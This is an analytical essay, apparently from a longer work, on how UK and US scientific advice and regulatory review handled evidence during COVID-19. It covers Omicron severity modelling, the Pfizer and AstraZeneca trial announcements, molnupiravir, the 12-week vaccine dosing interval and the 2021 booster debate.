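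The evidence from Britain was limited. Officials' briefing slides from mid-December, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, relied on 105 hospital admissions with Omicron. Ferguson's team reported on 16 December that it had found no evidence of lower severity but had very little hospital data. News coverage understandably turned this into the stronger claim that Omicron was "no less deadly".

The modellers mainly replied that severity mattered less than growth, a view SAGE held with high confidence on 7 December. If admissions double every two days, halving the virus's severity only delays a given number of admissions by two days, and an 80% reduction delays it by less than five. Restrictions also take at least two weeks to affect hospitals. SAGE warned that with a three-day doubling time, admissions could rise 16-fold after ministers had acted.

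This is a good argument for acting early, but it applies only while the growth continues. Every epidemic wave peaks, and the height of the peak in admissions depends on how many infected people need a hospital bed. SPI-M-O itself made this point in the week before Christmas, when it said that a 20% reduction in severity would mean four times as many admissions as an 80% reduction and would call for "a very different policy response". SAGE's high confidence on 7 December was therefore misplaced, at least on whether hospitals would cope, the question ministers cared most about.

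The critics are also right that ministers who see only the outcomes that would require action cannot judge how likely it is that they need to act. On 18 December Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, on Twitter why the published scenarios did not include one with a much milder Omicron. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations where they would have to decide something. Warwick did have runs at 10% severity, and the chairs published them five days after this exchange.

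Good evidence then came faster than the advisers had expected. SPI-M-O had said on 15 December that it would take four to six weeks to measure intrinsic severity, and its chairs wrote on 19 December that the main uncertainties were "not going to resolve quickly". Within three days, researchers released three studies, none of them peer reviewed, which SPI-M-O cited in its next statement:

- Nicole Wolter and colleagues in South Africa found that the odds of hospital admission were 80% lower with Omicron than with other variants circulating at the same time.
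- Aziz Sheikh and colleagues in Scotland counted 15 admissions where they would have expected about 47 with Delta.
- Ferguson's team found a 40% to 45% lower risk of spending a night in hospital in England.

By 23 December SAGE thought it likely, with medium confidence, that Omicron was intrinsically milder. Its members estimated that the reduction in hospital risk among those infected so far was between 15% and 80%, and warned that most of the data came from younger people. They had changed their assessment a day or so after the studies appeared. If SAGE discounted the South African evidence in early December, it stopped doing so soon after researchers produced a proper comparison.

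### What ministers decided

The cabinet met on 20 December and added no restrictions. Johnson said the next day that there was not enough evidence to justify tougher measures before Christmas, and he later decided against them for the New Year too. The government relied on Plan B and a faster booster campaign. Tougher measures would also have been politically difficult, since about 100 Conservative MPs had voted against COVID passes the previous week.

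Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland closed nightclubs and limited gatherings from just after Christmas. In early January about 1 in 20 people in Scotland and Wales had the virus, compared with 1 in 15 in England. The restrictions may have helped, but Omicron had also taken hold earlier in London than almost anywhere else.

SAGE did not repeat SPI-M-O's warning that its figures were not forecasts. The minutes of the *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* give a peak of at least 3,000 hospital admissions a day under Plan B and mention "many uncertainties". A minister who read only the minutes could still easily have taken 3,000 as a prediction.

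### Too late for Alpha, too alarmed about Omicron

The public inquiry reported on both episodes in November 2025. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes Alpha as "entirely foreseeable" and finds that all four UK governments failed to act until infections were critical. They kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while cases climbed, according to the inquiry's longer summary, reposted by a local blogger (Owl, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). The British Medical Association's magazine, The Doctor, reports that the inquiry called the repetition of earlier failings "inexcusable".

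Two House of Commons committees had been more forgiving in a 2021 report, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) later published as evidence. They accepted that stricter rules in the autumn would have slowed Alpha's spread, but argued that much of the case for an earlier lockdown depends on hindsight because nobody knew about the variant until December.

The committees are right about the autumn if the question is whether ministers should have prepared for this particular variant. The inquiry meant that some more transmissible variant was bound to appear, which is also true. The inquiry's criticism is strongest for mid-December, and that part does not depend on Alpha. On 17 December SAGE was already concerned that cases were rising in areas under the strictest rules. It warned that even a short period of growth could push hospital admissions in early January above the first wave's peak. That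 was reason enough to drop the Christmas plans. Ministers responded within a day of NERVTAG giving its view on Alpha, so they cannot have lost much time waiting for better science on the variant.

The inquiry also found "an element of risk" in how the four governments approached the second half of 2021. It said the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines had been less effective. Even with a milder variant and a vaccinated population, the UK had over 30,000 deaths of people with COVID-19 from November 2021 to June 2022. *The Spectator* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the country almost locked down over a threat that never arrived.

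The critics are right that the scenarios were poor. A range as wide as 3,000 to 10,000 should have included the outcome, and no Plan B scenario in the table did. But no lockdown followed, so the episode is weak evidence that the advice was harmful. Ministers read the warnings, questioned them and declined to impose further restrictions, which is how the system is supposed to work.

They were also taking a serious risk. If growth had continued, a week's delay could have meant several times as many admissions before new rules took effect. But they had two good reasons to wait. SAGE had told them on 16 December that the first British estimates of severity were about a week away. And in the modellers' simulations, a short lockdown reduced total admissions by only a little over 10%, because most of the infections it prevented happened after it ended instead. Its main benefit was to spread admissions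 out, which is much more valuable if hospitals are about to be overwhelmed. The severity estimates would help to show whether they were.

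## Company announcements of trial results and regulators' own review

Ministers could avoid imposing tougher rules in December 2021 largely because most adults had already had at least two vaccine doses. The first of those vaccines, from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, reached British patients before any journal had published the trial results. The NHS had also adopted dexamethasone before journal publication, based on a press release, but with the vaccine a regulator examined the trial before anyone acted on it.

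### Eight cases against 162

On 9 November 2020, BioNTech (2020) and Pfizer announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective, based on 94 cases of COVID-19 in a trial that had enrolled 43,538 people. They did not say how many of the 94 had received the vaccine. Nine days later, Pfizer (2020) reported a final count of 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, and put efficacy at 95%.

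The two groups were almost the same size, so dividing 8 by 162 gives nearly the right risk ratio. The FDA (2020) also took account of how long the researchers had followed each group, measured in person-years (one person followed for a year, or twelve people for a month):

- Vaccinated group: 8 cases in 2,214 person-years, or 3.6 per 1,000.
- Placebo group: 162 cases in 2,222 person-years, or 72.9 per 1,000.
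- Risk ratio: 3.6 ÷ 72.9 = 0.05.
- Efficacy: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, or 95%.

This result is robust, because efficacy would still have been 90% if the researchers had missed another eight cases among the vaccinated. But they had counted cases for only about 46 days per person on average, starting a week after the second dose, so nobody could tell how long protection would last. Fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill in that time, so the vaccine prevented about eight cases per 1,000 people.

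### What Pfizer left out

The FDA published its own account of the trial on 8 December. The table compares it with Pfizer's announcement of 18 November.

| | Pfizer's announcement | FDA's briefing document |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 95%, with no interval | 95.0% (90.3%–97.6%) |
| Severe COVID-19 | 1 case with the vaccine, 9 with placebo | The same from the first dose, but only 1 against 3 from a week after the second |
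| People aged 65 and over | Efficacy "over 94%" | 1 case against 19 |
| People left out for breaking trial rules | Not mentioned | 311 with the vaccine, 60 with placebo |
| COVID-like illness without a positive test | Not mentioned | 1,594 with the vaccine, 1,816 with placebo |
| Side effects | Severe fatigue in 3.8%, severe headache in 2.0% | Any fatigue in 62.9%, any headache in 55.1%; four cases of facial palsy against none |

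Pfizer's figures were accurate, but some were based on few cases. Only 20 cases occurred in older people, so the confidence interval for the vaccine's efficacy in that group runs from about 67% to 99.9%. The placebo group had three severe cases after the full course of injections, too few to show whether the vaccine prevented severe disease, and the trial missed its target for success on that measure.

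The FDA also listed open questions, including whether the vaccine prevented deaths, stopped people infecting others or worked in people with weak immune systems. In Pfizer's announcement, the longest discussion of uncertainty was the closing legal notice to investors, which warned that others might interpret the data differently.

### The MHRA's rolling review

The MHRA authorized the vaccine on 2 December 2020, 58 days after it began its review. A review normally takes about 210 days and begins once the company has sent a complete set of evidence. The MHRA instead used a rolling review, in which the company sends each package of data as soon as it is ready (Raine, 2025, *Witness Statement of Dame June Munro Raine CBE*). June Raine, who ran the agency, said it aimed to finish the inspections and the review of laboratory and manufacturing data before the final trial results arrived.

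BioNTech sent the MHRA its data between October and December, according to a Pfizer witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The final analysis used cases up to 14 November, so the MHRA had at most 18 days with the most important results. That was a short time, but the clinical and statistical assessors had only those results left to review. Specialists in manufacturing quality, animal studies, pharmacology and safety monitoring assessed the rest, and an independent expert group examined the data at the same time. The MHRA's laboratories then tested every batch before release.

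Some ministers credited Brexit for the speed, but the MHRA used an emergency power in regulations from 2012, while EU medicines law still applied in Britain. Anthony Fauci, the leading American infectious disease official, suggested that the British had been less careful than the FDA, then apologized. Experts commissioned by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that rolling review had not made any of the vaccines less safe or effective, according to the inquiry's hearing transcript, *14 January 2025* (2025).

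The review had one notable gap, in that the MHRA relied on other countries' regulators to check how doctors had run the trial. The agency received all the safety data, but the trial had no UK sites before authorization, and Raine says that monitoring trials abroad was outside the MHRA's remit.

### The FDA's public route

Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November, and the agency authorized the vaccine on 11 December. The FDA spent about as long on the final results as the MHRA did, but did far more of the work in public. It put its 53-page analysis online two days before its advisory committee met, as Oakes (2020) reported in *VRBPAC to hear of high*. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their own version in *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* (2020).

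The FDA receives individual participants' records and can rerun a company's analyses. European regulators, whose system the MHRA was just leaving, generally assess the company's analyses and ask for more if they have doubts. FDA staff used their own software to search the side-effect reports for patterns that might indicate a particular disease. They found slightly more possible allergic reactions in the vaccine group than in the placebo group (137 against 111) and no other imbalance.

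The FDA's reviewers also tested whether the exclusions had made the vaccine look more effective than it was. Five times as many vaccinated people as placebo recipients had been excluded, which could have hidden cases, and it was odd of the FDA to describe exclusions as "generally balanced". But when the reviewers included those people, they counted 9 cases in the vaccine group and 172 in the placebo group, and efficacy was 94.8%.

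The committee met online in open session on 10 December and voted 17–4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks (Oakes (2020), in *Pfizer COVID vax gets thumbs up from FDA's VRBPAC*). Some of the dissenters objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds because the efficacy analysis, which was public, had only 153 people of that age. One of them, in the placebo group, had caught COVID-19.

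Americans could watch the experts disagree, but in Britain the equivalent discussions took place in private, and the MHRA published product information and an assessment report only after the decision. From June 2020 it also had to clear its public announcements with ministers. Raine insists that this did not affect the agency's scientific independence, and nothing suggests that it did here, but outsiders had to take that on trust.

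### Why a regulator can be stricter than a journal

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial on 10 December, the day the FDA's committee met. The headline result was the same 8 cases against 162, as BioNTech noted when it announced the paper. British vaccinations had begun two days earlier, so waiting for the journal would have delayed them by only two days. Waiting would also have added little, because a journal's referees could not have inspected the factory, rerun the analysis from participants' records or refused to let the company sell the product until it answered their questions.

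The FDA had also set its requirements before it saw the results. It wanted efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%, and a median follow-up of two months after the last dose. The legal test was the same "may be effective" standard it had applied to hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma, which it had authorized without convening a public committee or requiring a randomized trial. It demanded much more evidence for a vaccine because millions of healthy people would receive it. A regulator can thus choose how strict its review is, even under the same legal standard.

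Regulators can also miss problems at trial sites. Brook Jackson, who briefly worked for a contractor at Texas sites in the Pfizer trial, told *The BMJ* in 2021 that staff had falsified data and been slow to follow up side effects. She had complained to the FDA in September 2020, but it did not inspect those sites. By the time it gave the vaccine full approval in August 2021, it had inspected 9 of the trial's 153 sites. The contractor enrolled only about 1,000 of the 44,000 participants, so the efficacy figure would hardly change even if her account is right in every detail. It is still fair to criticize the FDA's weak inspection, since the agency could not have known in advance that any problems were confined to a few sites.

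The trial was too small for any review to find very rare side effects. If a reaction affects one person in 100,000, a trial with about 22,000 vaccinated people has roughly a four in five chance of recording no cases. Regulators therefore relied on monitoring after authorization. The day after vaccinations began, the MHRA warned people with a history of serious allergic reactions not to have the vaccine, because two NHS workers had reacted badly.

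### AstraZeneca's 70%

AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford announced on 23 November 2020 that their vaccine was 70% effective on average. That figure combined results from two groups that had received different doses. The counts below are from the paper that *The Lancet* published two weeks later.

| Doses | Cases with the vaccine | Cases in the comparison group | Efficacy (95% interval, 95.8% for the combined row) |
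|---|---|---|---|
| Half dose, then full dose | 3 of 1,367 | 30 of 1,374 | 90% (67%–97%) |
| Two full doses | 27 of 4,440 | 71 of 4,455 | 62% (41%–76%) |
| Combined | 30 of 5,807 | 101 of 5,829 | 70% (55%–81%) |

The announcement included the 90% and 62% figures, but the combined figure of 70% did not describe what any patient could expect, because no health service was going to give a mixture of the two regimens. The companies also failed to mention that the half dose had begun with a discrepancy in measuring the vaccine's strength, or that nobody in the half-dose group was over 55. Moncef Slaoui, who led the American vaccine programme, disclosed the group's age limit a day later.

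The announcement had combined results from two dosing regimens, which the MHRA considered separately. On 30 December it authorized the regimen of two full doses. Its advisers thought the group given a half dose first had probably done better because of the longer gap between doses, not because of the smaller first dose. A careful peer reviewer could have raised the same point, but the MHRA could also decide which regimen patients would get.

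### The safety board and the 79%

AstraZeneca announced better results from its American trial on 22 March 2021. Efficacy was 79%, based on 141 cases among 32,449 participants, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. Within hours, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases said the trial's safety board was concerned that the company might have used outdated information and given an incomplete view of efficacy.

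Like RECOVERY's monitoring committee, the board could compare the treatment groups while the trial was still running. It knew about cases that had accumulated since 17 February, the cutoff for AstraZeneca's announcement. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reported that the board, in a letter to the company, put efficacy at between 69% and 74%.

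AstraZeneca replied that it had planned the interim analysis in advance and that newer data were consistent with it. On 25 March it released a fuller analysis of 190 cases, which put efficacy at 76% (68% to 82%). The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a final figure of 74% that September, which was the top of the board's range.

The company was right that 79% was compatible with the later results, since it lies inside the new interval. The vaccine was clearly effective at any of these figures. But AstraZeneca publicized older, more favourable results when it already had newer ones. Journal referees would probably have taken months to discover this, if they discovered it at all. The safety board could object the same day because it had seen the data independently of the company. The public correction also did some harm, because it came when several European countries had just paused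 the vaccine over blood clots and confidence in it was already low.

### Molnupiravir

The drug company Merck announced on 1 October 2021 that its antiviral pill, molnupiravir, had roughly halved the risk of hospital admission or death in a trial of unvaccinated people at high risk. The trial's monitoring board had recommended stopping recruitment early because the results looked so good, so those results may have exaggerated the benefit. On 4 November, the MHRA became the first regulator to authorize the drug, 22 days before Merck published the full analysis.

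| Patients | Admitted or died: molnupiravir | Admitted or died: placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis | 28 of 385 (7.3%) | 53 of 377 (14.1%) |
| Full analysis | 48 of 709 (6.8%) | 68 of 699 (9.7%) |
| Added since the interim analysis | 20 of 324 (6.2%) | 15 of 322 (4.7%) |

The full analysis showed a 30% reduction, with an interval from 1% to 51%. The last row, calculated by subtracting the first row from the second, shows that patients added after the interim analysis did slightly worse on molnupiravir than on placebo. Chance could easily explain this difference, but it could also explain part of the impressive interim result.

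Regulators reached different conclusions from the full trial results for Merck's drug molnupiravir. The FDA's advisory committee backed it by only 13 votes to 10, and the agency authorized it in December 2021. In February 2023 the EU regulator's committee recommended refusing it, and Merck later withdrew the application.

The MHRA had been reviewing the drug itself for 127 days, more than twice as long as it spent on the Pfizer vaccine, rather than simply accepting a press release. But its assessors could not examine results that did not yet exist. Faster approval is worth much less when the health service is not ready to use the product, and the NHS did not begin giving antivirals to its highest-risk patients at home until 16 December. The assessors could therefore have waited for the results with little delay to treatment.

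The government made one very good decision, which was to offer molnupiravir to a wider group of patients through a trial. PANORAMIC compared the drug with usual care in about 25,000 people who were over 50 or had health problems, 94% of whom had received at least three vaccine doses. Christopher Butler and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 105 people on the drug entered hospital or died, compared with 98 on usual care. The odds ratio was 1.06 (0.81 to 1.41), which rules out a 30% reduction in this group. Patients on the drug reported recovering about four days sooner, but they knew they were taking it.

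PANORAMIC's results are compatible with those of Merck's trial, because vaccination had already made hospital admission rare. But Merck's trial had excluded vaccinated people, who made up most of those in Britain who might have taken the drug in 2022. The government had ordered more than 2.2 million courses by the end of 2021, most of them after the full analysis had lowered the estimated benefit to 30%.

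### The argument over closed data

Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ* and a pharmacy researcher at the University of Maryland, argued in January 2021 that outsiders needed the raw data from the Pfizer trial. He wrote that adding the illnesses without a positive test to the confirmed cases would give 1,602 cases in the vaccine group and 1,978 in the placebo group, and efficacy of only 19%.

That calculation is a poor guide to the vaccine's efficacy. Colds and flu cause similar symptoms, and nobody expected a COVID-19 vaccine to prevent them. If the tests missed some real cases, they probably missed a similar share in each group, which would leave the risk ratio about the same. But Doshi was right that only the company and the regulators could check.

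A year later Doshi and two other *BMJ* editors complained that Pfizer would not consider requests for the data until May 2025. The FDA had most of the records, but when researchers sued for them, it offered to release 500 pages a month. At that rate, releasing the roughly 450,000 pages would have taken 75 years. A judge ordered the FDA to release 55,000 pages a month instead.

Regulators and companies can reasonably reply that trial records contain personal medical details and that redacting them takes staff time. Raine says the MHRA may withhold commercially sensitive and personal information, and anything that would harm a review in progress. The strongest reply is that independent researchers checked the main result by other means. In February 2021 Noa Dagan and colleagues compared 596,618 vaccinated Israelis with as many similar unvaccinated people, and found the Pfizer vaccine 94% effective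 against symptomatic illness.

This works for a large effect in a product that millions of people use, but much less well for rare harms or small benefits. In 2022 Joseph Fraiman and colleagues used published tables to estimate that the Pfizer vaccine caused about 10 extra serious adverse events of particular concern per 10,000 people, with an interval from slightly below zero to 21. Critics objected that Fraiman and colleagues had counted events instead of people, so one very ill participant could count several times. The researchers agreed that settling the matter required individual records, which they did not have.

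Before COVID-19, the UK spent more than £400 million stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu, partly based on company trials that outsiders could not fully examine. Tom Jefferson, Doshi and colleagues eventually obtained the full trial reports and concluded in 2014 that the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day, with no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers still thought it saved lives in hospital, based on patient records from observational studies. Governments could avoid some of these disputes by making access to anonymized records a condition of large purchases. They have the most bargaining power before they sign the contract, and approved researchers could analyse the records on a secure system without the company publishing them.

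## Vaccine dosing intervals and boosters

In Pfizer's trial, nearly everyone received the second dose about three weeks after the first, and the MHRA authorized the vaccine on that evidence. Four weeks later, the UK decided to leave up to 12 weeks between doses, an interval nobody had tested for this vaccine.

### How JCVI reached 12 weeks

JCVI first discussed delaying second doses on 30 November 2020, because supplies might arrive late. Lim (2024), who chaired JCVI's COVID-19 work, recalls in *Third Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* that modelling suggested a longer interval could double the number of people with one dose in the short term. He says the members kept to two doses on the tested schedule, partly because the vaccine's emergency authorization did not allow advice that departed from its terms.

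By 22 December Alpha was spreading fast, and the NHS could give vaccines faster than manufacturers could supply them. JCVI agreed to prioritise first doses over second doses for both the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines. It confirmed this on 29 December and published the advice the next day, when the MHRA also changed its dosing information for the Pfizer vaccine. According to Lim, JCVI had settled its advice before the MHRA made that change and never discussed the interval directly with Pfizer. The MHRA had therefore carefully reviewed a schedule that most British patients would not get.

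The UK Chief Medical Officers (2020) explained the decision in a letter to doctors on 31 December. Just over a million people had received a first dose, while about 30 million in the priority groups had no protection. Every 1,000 second doses given in January would leave 1,000 other people waiting for their first.

JCVI also had to assume that protection would last for 12 weeks and that a late second dose would still work. It had some evidence for AstraZeneca's vaccine. Efficacy was 65.4% with more than six weeks between doses and 53.4% with less, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccination* (2021). Andrew Pollard, who led the Oxford trials, said the immune response was about three times greater after a gap of two to three months than after four weeks.

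For Pfizer's vaccine, the committee had to guess the effect of a longer gap between doses from what was known about other vaccines, and its guess was sensible. JCVI's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021) notes that a longer gap improves the response to the second dose of most vaccines, and that there was no strong evidence that the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines would differ much.

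### 52% or 89% from one trial

The trial's published figure for the first dose of Pfizer's vaccine was 52% efficacy, while JCVI used 89%. Both came from the same participants.

| Days counted | Cases with vaccine | Cases with placebo | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose until second dose | 39 | 82 | 52% (30%–68%) |
| Days 15 to 21 | About 2 | About 18 | 89% (52%–97%) |
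| Two weeks after first dose until second dose | About 2 | About 27 | 93% (69%–98%) |

Public Health England calculated the 89% figure. *Researchers urge delay in administering Pfizer vaccine's second dose* (Cyprus Mail, 2021) reports that two researchers in Canada, Danuta Skowronski and Gaston De Serres, derived the 93% figure from documents Pfizer had given the FDA. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

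Public Health Ontario's *Review of “Safety and efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine”* (2020) notes that the trial's vaccine and placebo groups had similar numbers of cases until about day 12. The 52% estimate includes people who caught the virus before the vaccine could have protected them, so 89% is a better estimate of protection in the third week, although it is based on only about 20 cases.

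The 52% was also irrelevant to JCVI's choice, because under either schedule everyone has only one dose until day 21. The 89% was not enough to decide between the schedules either, because the trial had almost no data on how people with only one dose fared between day 22 and day 84.

### How good the first dose had to be

Anthony Harnden, JCVI's deputy chair, and two colleagues estimated in The BMJ's *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme* (2021) that a million extra first doses would prevent about 3,000 to 4,000 deaths among people over 80. They assumed that one dose was 70% to 90% effective, and did not subtract the deaths that the same doses would have prevented as second doses.

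Their figures imply about 4,300 deaths per million unvaccinated people over 80. If two doses are 95% effective, the comparison looks like this:

| Protection from one dose after week 3 | Deaths prevented by a million first doses | Deaths prevented by a million second doses |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 3,800 | 260 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| 52% | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| 40% | 1,700 | 2,400 |

First doses prevent more deaths than second doses as long as one dose is more than 47.5% effective, half the 95% for two. JCVI's decision could therefore be right even if the 89% estimate was wrong, provided protection didn't fall sharply over the following two months.

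The calculation assumes that everyone has the same risk of dying. That was roughly true while the NHS was vaccinating only the very old, but not once first doses reached younger people. If one dose was 70% effective, a second dose for someone over 80 would do more good than a first dose for anyone with less than about a third of that person's risk. JCVI could have set a shorter interval for the oldest patients, but it chose the same 12-week maximum for everyone.

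### The objections

On 4 January, the FDA (2021) called such changes "premature and not rooted solidly in the available evidence". It said people were misreading the first-dose figures, since 98% of participants in Pfizer's trial had received both doses. Pfizer and BioNTech said they had no data showing that protection from the first dose lasted beyond 21 days.

WHO's vaccine advisers took a middle position. WHO's *Interim recommendations for use of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, BNT162b2* (2021) allowed countries short of vaccine to wait up to 42 days between doses, because intervals in the trial had ranged from 19 to 42 days. The EU's regulator set the same limit.

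John Robertson, a surgeon at the University of Nottingham, and four other academics argued in The BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccines* (2021) that experience with older vaccines might not apply, because no company had brought an mRNA vaccine into late-stage human trials before 2020. In animals, antibodies from similar vaccines fell markedly about 28 days after the first injection. Robertson and his colleagues wanted JCVI to publish its data before changing the schedule, and they wanted a randomized trial to compare the two intervals.

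Harnden and his co-authors replied that both vaccines cause the body to make the same viral protein, so there was no immunological reason to expect protection from one dose of Pfizer's vaccine to fade faster. This reply did not really answer the point about mRNA, because the two vaccines deliver the instructions for that protein differently.

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, initially objected to the broken appointments, calling them "unreasonable and totally unfair". Contacting 2,000 elderly or vulnerable patients would take a team of five about a week. Later in January, the BMA asked Whitty to cut the maximum interval to six weeks, according to BBC News' *Covid*. Its chair, Chaand Nagpaul, accepted that protection would not vanish after six weeks but said nobody knew how much would remain. Other doctors disagreed, and the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh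 supported JCVI and urged patience.

The virologist Paul Bieniasz warned that having many partially immune people during a severe outbreak was how one would breed a vaccine-resistant virus. Yvonne Doyle, Public Health England's medical director, argued that protecting more people would give the virus fewer opportunities. Neither had data to settle the question. Delta and Omicron, the two variants that later caused the most trouble, were first detected in India and southern Africa, so there is no sign that the British schedule produced them.

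The critics were right that JCVI was extrapolating. But keeping the tested schedule would have left millions of vulnerable people without any vaccine during the worst weeks of the winter. Stephen Evans, a drug safety specialist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, made this point at the time. Quebec's public health institute, INSPQ, also recommended giving first doses to all six of its initial priority groups before starting second doses.

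JCVI's delay in publishing its reasoning is harder to defend. It released a short statement on 31 December but, according to its *Prioritising the first COVID-19 vaccine dose* (2021), did not add its comparison of the one-dose and two-dose strategies until 26 January. For nearly four weeks, doctors had to persuade worried patients to accept the change without seeing that comparison. The government funded a trial that compared antibody levels after intervals of four and 12 weeks, but it never ran one large enough to compare rates of illness.

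### What the preprints of 2021 found

Two preprints released on 22 February 2021 provided the first good evidence on protection beyond three weeks. Victoria Hall and colleagues followed 23,324 health workers at English hospitals who took regular tests whether or not they had symptoms. Eleftheria Vasileiou and colleagues used health records covering almost everyone in Scotland. *The Lancet* published both papers in April.

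| Effectiveness of one dose | Preprint | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, against infection, from 21 days (health workers) | 72% (58%–86%) | 70% (55%–85%) |
| Pfizer, against hospital admission, at 28–34 days (Scotland) | 85% (76%–91%) | 91% (85%–94%) |
| AstraZeneca, against hospital admission, at 28–34 days (Scotland) | 94% (73%–99%) | 88% (75%–94%) |

The Scottish estimates changed enough between the preprint and the published version to reverse the ranking of the two vaccines. Using the preprint to choose between them would have been a mistake, but officials who only wanted to know whether one dose kept people out of hospital would have reached the right answer from either version.

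These were observational studies, and people who get vaccinated first differ from those who wait. In a third preprint, by Jamie Lopez Bernal and colleagues at Public Health England, people over 80 had up to 48% higher odds of testing positive in the first nine days after vaccination than unvaccinated people of the same age. The vaccine could hardly have caused this, and the NHS had probably vaccinated people at higher risk of infection first, which would make the vaccine look less effective than it was. Even so, the team found that one dose prevented about 60% of symptomatic illness in people over 70 after four weeks and about 80% of hospital admissions in people over 80.

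In May, Helen Parry and colleagues in Birmingham reported in a preprint that people over 80 who had waited 12 weeks for their second dose had peak antibody levels 3.5 times as high as those who had waited three. The 12-week group had weaker responses from T cells, another part of the immune defence. In July, Rebecca Payne and colleagues found about twice as many neutralizing antibodies in health workers who had waited around ten weeks as in those who had waited three or four, but antibody levels in the ten-week group had dropped during the wait. Both sides had been partly right, since the longer interval gave a better final response but left people less protected before the second dose.

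Other authorities came to accept longer intervals between doses. Canada's vaccine advisers endorsed a gap of up to four months in March, and in June WHO accepted 12 weeks for countries with severe shortages and high infection rates. Matt Keeling and colleagues at Warwick later estimated in *Nature Communications* that the 12-week interval had prevented between 4,000 and 9,000 deaths in England by September 2021. Keeling had advised the government through SPI-M-O, and the estimate comes from a model, but the benefit it found is consistent with the studies of actual patients.

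One dose remained well above 47.5% effective against hospital admission, which supports the 12-week decision. JCVI had expected this but could not have known it. Hallett's April 2026 statement, which called the development and distribution of vaccines one of the pandemic's success stories, is weaker evidence because it judged the whole programme, which could have succeeded with either interval.

### Delta and the return to eight weeks

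On 22 May 2021, Public Health England released a study of the Delta variant as a preprint. Lopez Bernal and colleagues analysed 1,054 Delta cases and estimated that one dose of either vaccine was 34% effective against symptomatic illness from Delta (21% to 44%), compared with 51% for Alpha. Two doses of Pfizer's vaccine were 88% effective against Delta.

This reversed which dose of the Pfizer vaccine added more protection against symptomatic illness. The first dose now added about 34 percentage points and the second about 54. Second doses had therefore become the better use of scarce vaccine, at least for preventing illness in people with similar risks.

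On 14 May, eight days before the preprint came out, JCVI advised cutting the interval from 12 weeks to eight for people over 50 and others in the priority groups, so the preprint's publication did not prompt the change. JCVI may have seen early figures, but concern about Delta's rapid spread was enough to justify the change. Most vulnerable people had also had their first dose by then, so giving second doses sooner no longer meant delaying first doses for the people most likely to die. The government extended the eight-week interval to all adults in early July.

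The version of the study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 21 July included 4,272 Delta cases. Its estimate of effectiveness was slightly lower for one dose, at 31% (25% to 36%), and still 88% for two Pfizer doses. A second Public Health England preprint, released in June, found that even one dose was much better at preventing hospital admission with Delta, with an effectiveness of 94% for Pfizer's vaccine and 71% for AstraZeneca's. The single-dose strategy had therefore become much less effective at preventing illness, but it was still saving lives.

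### Israel's boosters and the White House date

Israel had vaccinated early, with doses three weeks apart, and infections among its vaccinated people rose in summer 2021. On 30 July it began offering a third dose to people over 60, before any major regulator had approved one.

On 18 August, American health officials announced that, from the week of 20 September, all adults could get a booster eight months after their second dose. Walensky and Janet Woodcock, by then the FDA's acting commissioner, signed the statement. They made the plan conditional on the FDA's review and on advice from CDC's vaccine committee. But the White House had given the public a date before the FDA had assessed whether a third dose was safe and effective for everyone.

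CDC published several studies that day. In New York State, vaccine effectiveness against infection had fallen from 92% in early May to 80% in late July. A study of 21 American hospitals found no such decline for admissions, with effectiveness of 86% in the first three months after vaccination and 84% in the next three. These data made a reasonable case for using boosters to prevent infections, but a weak one for using them to keep healthy younger adults out of hospital. The officials argued that protection against severe disease might fall next.

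The main evidence that boosters worked came from Israel. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues posted a preprint on about 1.1 million people over 60 in late August and published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 15 September. At least 12 days after a booster, the rate of confirmed infection was 11.3 times lower than among people with two doses. The rate of severe illness was 19.5 times lower, based on 29 severe cases in the booster group and 294 in the two-dose group.

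Critics suspected that the two groups differed in more than the booster. People who get a third dose early may be more careful in general. Someone who feels unwell or has just met an infected person will probably postpone the appointment, which makes the newly boosted look healthier. Boosted people may also get tested less often. The study covered only about a month.

Bar-On and colleagues checked some of this by also comparing boosted people with others who had received a booster only four to six days earlier, too recently for it to have had much effect. The reduction in infections was then 5.4-fold instead of 11.3-fold, because people in the first days after a booster already had about half the infection rate of those without one. Much of the 11.3-fold reduction probably reflected who had come forward for a booster and how they behaved, though a fivefold reduction is still large.

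### Two resignations and the advisory votes

On 31 August the FDA announced that Marion Gruber, the head of its vaccines office, and her deputy, Philip Krause, would leave that autumn. Press reports attributed their departure partly to anger that the White House and CDC had acted before the agency did. Two weeks later they and 16 other scientists argued in *The Lancet* that the evidence did not show a need for boosters in the general population. They warned that small biases could easily distort comparisons when a vaccine was already highly effective, and said the doses would save more lives if given to unvaccinated people.

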